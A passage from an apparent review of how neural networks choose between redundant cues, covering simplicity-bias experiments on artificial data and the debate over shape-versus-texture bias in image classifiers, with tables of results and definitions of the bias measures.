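Experimenters can find out which cue a network adopts by training it on data in which the cues are equally predictive, then testing it with the cues separated. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) reports an early experiment of this kind. The images were 30 × 30 grids of black and white pixels, divided into three classes. One cue was a pattern of 27 scattered pixels, which were spread evenly across the image, clustered in the centre or clustered in the corner. The other was a combination of three small symbols: one + and two ×s, two +s and one ×, or three +s. The symbols also took up 27 pixels in total, so neither cue covered a larger area.

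The researchers trained small networks on images with both cues or with only one, then tested them on each kind of image. These are the accuracies of networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

| Training images | Tested on both cues | Tested on pattern only | Tested on symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.5% | 96.2% | 33.3% |
| Pattern only | 79.2% | 99.3% | 33.5% |
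| Symbols only | 67.9% | 38.7% | 100% |
| Both cues, 23% of patterns wrong | 96.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% |

Networks trained on both cues could not classify images from the symbols alone, although the same kind of network learned the symbols perfectly when there was no pattern. They also ignored the symbols when both cues were present, so they did not fail just because images with only symbols were new to them. On test images where 23 per cent of the patterns pointed to the wrong class, their accuracy was 75.6 per cent, close to the 77 per cent a network would score by always following the pattern.

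The networks also learned the pattern faster than the symbols. When trained on one cue alone, they needed about 95 passes through the training data to learn the pattern and 849 to learn the symbols. When 23 per cent of the patterns were wrong during training, the networks learned both cues.

### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen used cues closer to those in photographs. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, at a random position and tilt. During training, either shape and colour or shape and texture each predicted the label perfectly, while the third property varied independently. They then measured how well each property could be decoded from two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50.

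When shape and colour were redundant, colour was much more decodable than shape, but shape was more decodable than texture when those two were redundant. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was less decodable after training on shape and colour than before training, even though shape predicted every training label.

The order was the same in untrained networks. Before any training, colour was perfectly decodable from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, followed by shape and then texture. This suggests that the architecture already favours some cues. However, the experiment with redundant image cues measured what the networks represented. It did not include a conflict test to show which cue determined their answers.

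Scimeca and colleagues did measure answers. They trained networks on a diagonal set, in which all the cues changed together, and tested them on every combination of cue values. With K cues of L values each, the *unbiased accuracy* for cue k is

acc_k = (1/L^K) · Σ P(the network answers i_k on combination i₁, …, i_K)

where the sum runs over all L^K combinations and i_k is the value of cue k. This is the accuracy the network would have if cue k gave the right answer on every image. A network that follows only colour scores 1 for colour and 1/L for shape, because the two cues agree by coincidence in that share of combinations. With three values per cue, a score of 33.3 per cent for shape is therefore what one expects from a network that ignores it.

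With two cues, 1/L is also the lowest possible score for a network that gets every diagonal image right. With three cues, the score can fall below 1/L. If each cue has three values, a network that matches a cue's labels only on the diagonal images scores 3/27, or 11 per cent, for that cue.

The score also may not show how a network combines cues. In the example of red circles and blue squares, the "both" rule scores 75 per cent for colour and 75 per cent for shape. Averaging the scores of two training runs, one that follows colour and one that follows shape, gives the same figures.

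Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained each ten times from different starting weights. On DSprites, a collection of simple drawn objects, all three architectures had an unbiased accuracy near 100 per cent for colour. For the fully connected network and the transformer, the other cues scored about 33.3 per cent. ResNet-20 favoured colour less strongly and also picked up scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the predictive cues, the networks favoured scale.

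On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, although no cue dominated as colour had on DSprites. The order was the same across architectures. No single cue explained the networks' perfect accuracy on diagonal images, and the researchers suspected that the networks were using another cue that nobody had labelled. The networks may instead have combined the three cues. With two values per cue, a majority vote would be right on every diagonal image and score 75 per cent for each cue.

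### The smallest network that can learn a cue

To explain the order in which networks preferred the cues on DSprites, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by the number of adjustable parameters a network needed to learn it. For each cue, they trained ResNet-20 at different widths on labels determined by that cue alone and recorded the number of parameters at which training error fell below 1 per cent.

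| Cue | Parameters needed | Preference rank in ResNet-20 | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Parameter count is only a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, and another family of networks might rank the cues differently. But the researchers measured it on data where a single cue determined the labels, so it does not depend on which cue the networks adopted when trained on the ambiguous data. The ranking matches ResNet-20's preferences exactly.

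The last column comes from a test of how firmly a network keeps to its cue. The researchers trained a network to follow one cue, using labels that only this cue could predict. They then moved its weights some distance and retrained it for 50 passes on the ambiguous data. The further they could move the weights without the network switching to another cue, the larger the original cue's *basin of attraction*.

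Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large displacements, and those that had followed other cues gradually switched to colour as the displacement grew. Networks that had followed shape switched less readily than those that had followed scale, which reverses the order of the two cues in the other two columns. This may be because both cues were competing with colour. The test therefore did not show which of the two a network would adopt if colour were absent. Moving two networks' weights by the same distance may also change their behaviour by different amounts.

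In a second test, the researchers looked for a path through the space of possible weights from a network that followed the preferred cue to one that followed another cue, with almost zero error on the ambiguous training data along the whole path. The networks usually switched cues once, and quickly. On the path from colour to orientation, they followed colour almost until the orientation end, and on the path from ethnicity to gender, they followed ethnicity for more than half the way.

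Scimeca and colleagues conclude that solutions based on the preferred cue are more abundant, as the theory of a simplicity prior would predict. The paths are weak evidence for this, since a single curve covers very little of a space with one dimension per weight.

### When the easier cue is less reliable

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. Each training example was a list of 50 numbers, and each number was a cue that predicted the label perfectly. On the first number, one class lay between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separated them. On each of the other numbers, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. The researchers then rotated the data so that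 a cue did not correspond to one position in the network's input.

Shah and colleagues tested which cues the networks relied on by replacing a cue's values in the test data with values drawn at random from other examples, so that the cue no longer carried information about the label. When they did this to the simple cue, the networks could no longer rank the two classes better than chance. When they did it to all the complex cues at once, the networks still performed perfectly and their confidence did not change. They call this *extreme* simplicity bias. In the linear example of the previous section, the weaker cue still supplied a fifth of the output, whereas here the complex cues had no measurable effect.

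Networks still relied on the one simple cue when the researchers raised the number of complex cues to 249, although networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex ones and reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. It holds even when the gap between the classes is much narrower on the simple cue than on the complex one, so the network does not rely on the simple cue merely because that cue separates the classes more widely.

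They repeated the test with images of a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone. The two cues may not have been exactly equal for these networks, since one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach only 95.4 per cent accuracy from the photographs.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple cue correct only 95 per cent of the time, while complex cues with seven bands remained perfect. The networks still relied on the simple cue alone and reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new data, though they would have reached 100 per cent without it. Trying different learning rates and other training settings did not improve the result. Accuracy on the training data was between 98 and almost 100 per cent, so the networks had probably memorised many of the exceptions to the simple cue instead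 of learning a complex cue.

Hermann and Lampinen found a similar trade-off in a network trained on lists of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue. The hard cue was an exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two particular digits is 1, and it was right 90 per cent of the time. They varied how predictive the easy cue was, then measured how much the network relied on each cue using test data in which the other was uninformative. The network relied on the hard cue when the easy one had low predictivity, but it preferred the easy cue when that cue was right 80 per cent of the time, even though the hard cue was right more often.

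This preference is a mistake even on the training distribution. The two cues erred independently, so the hard cue alone was right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of examples and the easy cue alone in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent. When they disagreed, the hard cue was right 69 per cent of the time, so the best policy was always to follow it. The networks had only 256 training examples, which may have made the hard cue more difficult to find.

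However, a network does not always end up relying mainly on the cue it learns first. When the easy cue was right 65 per cent of the time, the network learned it early but then shifted towards the hard one. Such a weak easy cue left a lot of error that the network could remove by using the hard cue.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

In most of these experiments, the cues differed in many ways at once. Hermann and colleagues could set predictivity and availability independently in their artificial data. Each example starts from two numbers, z_s for a potential shortcut and z_c for the core cue. Each number follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +μ for one label and −μ for the other, and its sign predicts the label. A larger μ makes the cue more predictive, and at μ = 1.28 the sign predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time.

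The generator then multiplies each number by a random direction to get a vector of 100 values, and adds the two vectors to form the input. A cue's availability depends on the two controls from the previous section: *amplification*, which makes the cue's vector longer, and *nesting* in layers of a random network.

After training, the researchers tested each network on 900 evenly spaced pairs of z_s and z_c, many of them in conflict. If ŷ is the network's answer, 0 or 1, and n is the number of test pairs, then

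reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Reliance is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core cue and 0 for one that uses both equally. The second line makes a correction because some use of the shortcut can be sensible. For example, with predictivities of 85 and 90 per cent and the correlation of 0.6 that the researchers used, the best classifier still uses z_s, though it gives z_c about 2.5 times as much weight.

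When both cues were right 90 per cent of the time, the networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased in tests where the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core cue but was right 85 per cent of the time and the core cue 90 per cent. The bias was also larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. When amplification was equal, the networks preferred a shallowly nested cue to a deeply nested one.

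In the theory that accompanies the experiments, predictivity and availability trade off. In a wide network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, the bias favours the more amplified cue if its amplification multiplied by μ is also larger than the other cue's. To be favoured, a cue that is right 85 per cent of the time would need about 1.24 times the amplification of one that is right 90 per cent of the time. The bias changes direction at that ratio, which is not the point at which a trained network starts to follow the shortcut.

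Linear networks showed little bias because noisy cues, unlike perfectly redundant ones, determine a best weighting, as the previous section explained. When two cues each have 90 per cent predictivity and their correlation is 0.6, they point to different labels in about 12 per cent of training examples, or nearly 400 of the 3,200. By symmetry, the best weighting gives z_s and z_c equal weight. If z_s is made 32 times larger, a linear network can give it a weight 32 times smaller and produce the same outputs. The bias in nonlinear networks is more surprising, because their training data penalised it.

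Hermann and colleagues also tested availability in images. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours depended on z_s and z_c. As the circle grew from one to five times its original area, an 18-layer residual network relied on it more. At four times the area, the network preferred the circle even when the circle was less predictive than the square. In photographs of birds, enlarging the bird or removing patches of the background made networks more likely to identify birds correctly against a misleading background.

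A cue's availability is harder to separate from its predictiveness without such control over the data. Lim and colleagues' measure of a shortcut's availability rose as they strengthened the shortcut's correlation with the true label. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

### Optimisers and architectures

Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias with several training methods, but later work suggests that the choice of optimiser matters. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam, a widely used method that scales each weight's steps according to its recent gradients. In their artificial data, a single threshold on the first coordinate nearly separated the classes. The second coordinate lay near zero for one class and to either side of zero for the other. Networks trained by gradient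 descent used only the first coordinate, whereas those trained with Adam used both.

The researchers proved this difference for a simplified form of Adam in which every weight moves by the same amount at each step and the gradient determines only the direction. The linear example with colour of strength 2 and shape of strength 1 suggests why this helps the weaker cue. Both weights, w, start at zero and grow equally until 2w + w = 1. Each reaches 1/3, so colour supplies 67 per cent of the output, compared with 80 per cent under gradient descent.

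However, Adam does not remove the preference. Scimeca and colleagues trained their fully connected network and ResNet-20 with Adam, and both still followed colour. Different kinds of network also respond differently to Adam. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks usually learn simpler mappings faster. For a residual network trained on images with stochastic gradient descent, the correlation between complexity and learning time was 0.67. With Adam it was −0.51, so the network tended to learn more complex mappings sooner.

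Architecture can also affect which cues are easy to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses cues built from strings of zeros and ones. The correct label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the string is odd or even. A longer string makes the cue less available, and wrong labels make it less predictive. Transformers were less sensitive to noise than fully connected networks, but they had difficulty learning complex cues, even when these were highly predictive and there was plenty of data. Fully connected networks improved steadily on complex cues as the amount of data increased.

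Paren's transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected network of the same nominal width, and the two also differed in learning rate and regularisation, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. In tests with a single cue and a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could slow the transformer's learning enough to lower its final accuracy, so the length of training also affects whether a network learns a difficult cue.

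In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), the cues were artificial marks whose position and brightness correlated with the class of an image. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, were less likely to rely entirely on the marks when trained at low learning rates. Vision transformers relied almost entirely on the marks, especially when they were not given each patch's position in the image.

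In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), Park, Lee and colleagues extended the redundant-cue design to small photographs. They laid one of ten textures over each photograph from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object, and varied how often the texture matched the object. When the texture always matched, two convolutional networks trained from scratch chose the texture on every conflict image.

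When texture and object matched in 75 per cent of training images, the networks still followed the texture on 75 per cent of conflict images and the object on 9 per cent, although the object was always the right answer. This looks like another case of availability outweighing predictivity, but the networks also had difficulty with the objects themselves. They identified the object in only 31 per cent of conflict images even when the texture carried no information about the class.

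Networks that had learned to ignore texture could also quickly come to prefer it. Networks first trained with uninformative textures followed the texture on 7 per cent of conflict images. After one pass through new data in which texture was highly predictive, they followed it on 83 per cent, and after 48 passes on 100 per cent.

### Few cues and many definitions of simplicity

The experimenters chose all the cues in these studies, usually two or three kinds at a time. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) write in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets because researchers lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. The results therefore show which of the tested cues a network prefers, but a network trained on ordinary photographs may use a cue that nobody thought to test.

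Although the studies use similar language, they also differ in how they measure a cue's ease, using training time, decodability before training, the number of pieces in a boundary, parameter count or amplification. Paren notes that researchers have no agreed definition of simplicity, though most proposed measures probably correlate outside specially constructed examples.

A common proposal is that networks learn low spatial frequencies, the broad patterns in an image, before fine detail. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues tested this with artificial images in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* The networks first learned whichever class had the most distinctive frequencies, even when these were the highest in the image. How easy a cue is to learn can therefore depend on the other classes in the dataset as well as on the cue itself.

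Most of the networks were small by current standards and started from random weights. Pretraining changes the starting point, but there is some evidence that pretrained networks still prefer easy cues. Hermann and colleagues trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Pretraining helped the network recognise birds, but changes to the background still affected which cue it used.

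Park and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to seven fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks. When texture and object always matched in training, the classifiers on average chose the texture on 86 per cent of images where the two conflicted and the object on 11 per cent. The networks trained from scratch never chose the object. Pretraining made the objects easier to use in this experiment, but the classifiers still mostly chose the texture when both cues were equally predictive.

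## Conflict tests of shape against texture in image models

The best-known conflict test in machine learning sets an object's shape against its texture. Unlike most of the networks in the previous section, the networks tested had learned from ordinary photographs. Nobody had made shape and texture equally predictive in those photographs, or measured how predictive each was. A network may follow texture because texture was easier to extract, because it predicted the correct label more often in training, or both. The test can reveal a preference but not its cause, and researchers now disagree about whether it measures the preference correctly.

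### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. The algorithm adjusts an image until it produces activations in a pretrained network similar to those from the first picture, and correlations between the network's features similar to those from the second. Given a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, it produces an image with the cat's outline and the elephant's skin texture.

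The researchers used 16 categories, including bear, bottle, cat, clock, elephant and truck. For each category, they collected ten photographs of an object on a white background and three pictures of its texture. For man-made objects, the texture picture usually showed many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly. They then combined every shape category with every texture category five times, which gave 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 images. In 80 of these, shape and texture come from the same category, so the other 1,200 contain a conflict.

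Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The networks had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the researchers converted their answers to the same 16 categories. They then calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

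This ratio ignores answers that match neither cue. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. Given the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned 64 per cent of its confidence to "Indian elephant" and almost none to any kind of cat.

People found it hard to ignore shape. When the researchers told another group to name the texture instead, the group's shape bias fell only to about 70 per cent, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024).

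Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But these pictures were unlike the training images, which could by itself explain the failure. The repainted images were meant to look more natural. As a further control, the researchers filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, so its size depends partly on how the conflicting images are made.

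### Why networks trained on photographs follow texture

Texture may simply be a very good cue in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, which examine only small windows of a picture and cannot relate distant parts to each other. With windows of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for ResNet-50.

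The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A BagNet trained and tested on the repainted photographs scored 10.0 per cent, while ResNet-50 scored 79.0 per cent. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent. The same architecture can therefore adopt either cue, depending on the data.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether texture is easier to learn in general. Their fairest comparison used Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one, so the two cues come from the same alphabet and differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding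 that shape was more decodable than texture when the two were redundant.

Part of the explanation is how engineers prepare the photographs. Standard training takes a new random crop of each photograph every time it is used, sometimes as small as 8 per cent of the picture. A small piece of a dog may show plenty of fur but no outline, so cropping makes shape less predictive. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Distorting the colours, blurring the pictures and adding noise also increased shape bias, and the effects added up.

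| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Random crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent distortion, training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

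In the first row, about 40 per cent of the network's answers matched neither cue, so the ratio excludes them. Shape answers more than tripled from the first row to the last, so the higher shape bias did not come only from a loss of texture answers.

One change to the training objective, however, raised shape bias mostly by making the network worse at recognising texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated, then retrained only its final part to classify objects. Its shape bias was 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for a network trained on class labels throughout. It gave the texture answer 29.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 for the other network, and the shape answer 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5.

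Other changes to the training objective affected shape bias less than changes to the training images did. A network trained with SimCLR to match differently distorted versions of the same photograph had a shape bias of 37.0 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent for an ordinary classifier trained with the same distortions. Replacing convolution with local attention also made little difference.

The texture-following networks still represented shape. Using the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers, a linear classifier could identify the shape in 77.9 per cent of conflict images. Using the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional block, it could do so in 66.2 per cent. Chance was 6.25 per cent. Shape was harder to decode from the layers after these, so some of the information was lost just before the networks' final output.

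Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures processed to imitate a newborn's eyesight, then gradually raised sharpness, colour and contrast sensitivity to adult levels. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34 per cent. The strongest version of the visual diet raised it to 90 per cent, close to the human range. A milder version raised it to 70 per cent and also increased accuracy from 63.0 to 65.0 per cent.

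Contrast had a larger effect than blur, which earlier work had concentrated on. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, Lu and colleagues split each picture into its spatial frequencies and deleted the weaker components, which carry texture. They kept the stronger ones, which mainly carry the overall structure of objects. Contrast development alone produced a shape bias of 73 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for blur alone and 85 per cent for all three changes together.

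The shape bias was lower when the researchers presented the same range of degraded pictures in random order, as learning-speed theories would suggest. However, the experiments by Park and colleagues showed that early training does not always prevent reliance on texture. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* applies a similar infant schedule to networks that learn from videos without labels, and includes a conflict test.

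### Problems with the images and the score

Kim and colleagues re-examined the conflict images and found that style transfer does not separate the two cues cleanly. Across many networks, those that were better at naming an image's "shape" category also tended to be better at recognizing line drawings, but not silhouettes, so the images test local contours more than whole outlines. Accuracy at naming the "texture" category also correlated with accuracy on pure shape pictures, so the transferred texture evidently included some of the object's shape.

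The cues are also unequal in strength. In an image that combines the shape of a keyboard with the texture of an elephant, the keyboard is unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On the conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. These images may be a poor test of whether people would choose texture, because people often cannot tell what the texture is.

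Limiting the networks to 16 categories distorts the results further. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for an image. Rabbit is not among the 16 categories, so the tester records "cat", although the network would normally answer "rabbit". With all classes available, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on average named the shape of conflict images 4 per cent of the time and the texture 21 per cent. With the restricted set, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. Calculated from these averages, shape bias is 16 per cent with all classes and 40 per cent with the restricted set.

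The ratio also doesn't measure how strongly a network responds to either cue. As Kim and colleagues compressed a network by reducing the precision of its numbers from 32 bits to 2, its accuracy on photographs fell but its shape bias rose. By their own measure, the network was becoming less sensitive to both cues.

That measure is part of their replacement test, REFINED-BIAS. It contains 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes, such as clock and hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. The researchers prepared pictures of each cue in isolation and checked them by eye. A network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet classes for each picture, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average of one divided by the rank of the right class:

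sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rank

If the right class ranks first, second and fourth for three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 0.58. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities. Reporting the sensitivities separately solves the problem with the ratio, because a network that recognises neither cue scores low on both.

People agreed much more about these pictures, at 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. But the pictures no longer put shape and texture in conflict, so the test cannot show which cue a network would follow if the two disagreed. It instead compares how well the network recognises hourglasses by shape with how well it recognises strawberries by texture, and the network may recognise one class better for unrelated reasons.

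Kim and colleagues support their test partly by showing that it gives the results they expected. For example, adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with tiny alterations chosen to fool it, had no significant effect on the new test. On the conflict images, it raised shape preference more than methods designed for that purpose. The researchers count this difference as support for the new test because adversarial training is not meant to teach shape. This is weak evidence, since their expectations could be wrong, but a study of visual anagrams described below reached a similar conclusion with a different method.

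### Removing cues instead of opposing them

Burgert and colleagues degraded one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories, instead of putting cues in conflict. They removed global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people also took the test. They chose from written category names because the researchers suspected that the silhouette icons in the original study had encouraged people to answer by shape.

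The table gives accuracy on the degraded pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in how they were trained. The second used a modern recipe that includes stronger augmentation and a longer schedule. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
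| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. They also degraded two cues at once. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained and very badly when only colour remained. When texture alone is degraded, a network can lose little accuracy because the other cues are enough, so the two-cue tests support their conclusion better than the single-cue tests do.

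In the table, people kept 97 per cent of their accuracy without global shape, but this does not show that they ignore outlines. A ninth of a photograph often contains enough of an animal to identify it, so local cues can substitute for a missing outline, as with the "either" rule in the first section.

A bigger difficulty is that the degradations were unequal. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape each one left, using fine detail as a measure of texture and edges as a measure of shape. The smoothing filter left 52 per cent of the texture and 80 per cent of the shape. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left all of the texture but only 18 per cent of the shape. The test therefore compares removing about half of the texture with removing more than four fifths of the shape, the problem Jiang and colleagues raised about suppression tests. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces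 meet, and these may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

The same method gave different results on other kinds of images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A field of crops, for example, has a characteristic texture but no characteristic shape. These differences are further evidence that the preference comes largely from the training data.

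### Whether "local shape" is another name for texture

The two sides disagree partly because they define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and accept that it may contain small shapes. A picture of many bottles is a bottle texture in this sense, although every bottle in it has a neck and a base. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of an object's parts as shape.

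Suppose a network recognises bottles by their necks and classifies a car covered in small bottles as a bottle. The conflict test counts this as a texture answer, while Burgert and colleagues would attribute the same answer to local shape. The smoothing filter preserves strong edges, so it would not remove the necks. Filtering an image to suppress texture could therefore leave much of what the conflict test counts as texture.

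However, local shape is more than fine surface pattern. In the 6 × 6 grid, each piece of the 224-pixel-wide photographs was about 37 pixels wide. The surface pattern inside each piece was intact, yet the standard ResNet-50 kept only 28 per cent of its accuracy. With the 3 × 3 grid, whose pieces were about 75 pixels wide, it kept 83 per cent. Apart from any effect of the false edges, this suggests that the network relied on structures, such as an animal's face or a wheel, that often fit inside the larger pieces but not the smaller ones.

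This also weakens the inference from BagNets that an unrestricted network uses only small patches. A BagNet with windows of at most 33 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 86.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Small patches are evidently enough to do well on ImageNet, but an unrestricted network may also use larger ones.

Both sides can therefore accept that the standard ResNet-50 used parts of objects more than whole outlines, but they still disagree about whether its answers on conflict images show what it relies on in ordinary photographs.

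### One network, two verdicts

Tests of ResNet-50 with standard training can disagree about whether texture or shape matters most. On the images made by Geirhos and colleagues, the network followed texture in 78 per cent of the answers that matched either cue, which suggests that texture matters most. Burgert and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture on the same training photographs. It kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 28 per cent without local shape, which suggests that shape matters most.

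A calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose a network adds up points from shape and texture and picks the class with the highest total. In an ordinary photograph, the right class gets 5 points and its strongest rival gets 3. The filter and the shuffle reduce the points from each cue by the amounts that Burgert and colleagues measured. In a conflict image, style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. The larger area makes texture more available, so we assume it doubles the points from texture.

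| Points from shape and texture | Texture filtered | Shape shuffled | Conflict image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 3.44, right | 2.54, wrong | 3 against 4, texture |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 3.30, right | 2.95, wrong | 2.5 against 5, texture |
| 2 and 3 | 3.16, right | 3.36, right | 2 against 6, texture |

The network in the middle row relies equally on shape and texture. The suppression test classifies it as relying on shape, because it fails only when shape is removed, but the conflict test classifies it as biased towards texture. The network in the top row relies more on shape, yet it also follows texture in the conflict test. With these numbers, the conflict test gives "texture" unless shape supplies more than two thirds of the points, while shuffling causes an error once shape supplies about half. The two tests therefore give opposite classifications for any network between those limits.

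The rival's score and the doubling of texture are invented, and real networks do not simply add two numbers. But the calculation shows that preference under conflict and loss under suppression are different quantities. Both depend on how strong the cues are in the test images, so neither gives a single figure for reliance that holds for all images. A conflict test helps predict what a network will do when cues disagree, if the test cues are about as strong as they will be in use. A suppression test is better for predicting what happens when one cue becomes unreadable.

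Kim and colleagues give a cleaner comparison because they ran the same pretrained ResNet-50 on two tests. Its texture preference was 0.77 on the original conflict images and 0.49 on their own images with isolated cues. The network recognised the two cues about equally well when each appeared alone, but mostly chose texture when they conflicted. The difference could come from a real preference for texture when the cues compete, the stronger texture in the conflict images, or the different classes in the two tests.

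Conflict tests and shuffling tests sometimes agree. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a network partly to imitate another that had learned from an event camera, which records changes in brightness and therefore mostly edges. This network chose shape on conflict images more often than an ordinary network did, and its accuracy fell more sharply when pieces of the picture were shuffled. The researchers treat the two tests as complementary and describe their result as a shift in preference towards shape, not as proof that the network relies less on texture.

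### Recognising an arrangement of parts

A network can score well for shape by recognising the contours of parts without registering how the parts fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks register the arrangement, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The local texture is identical, so a network cannot identify both animals from the pieces alone.

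The *configural shape score* is the share of pairs in which a network names both pictures correctly. There are nine categories, so guessing gives 1/81, about 1.2 per cent. BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, which suggests that features at the joins between pieces are not enough to solve the task. ResNet-50 scored 16.7 per cent. Two vision transformers of the same size and nearly equal ImageNet accuracy were also tested. The one trained on class labels scored 23.6 per cent, and SigLIP, trained on pictures paired with text, scored 77.8 per cent.

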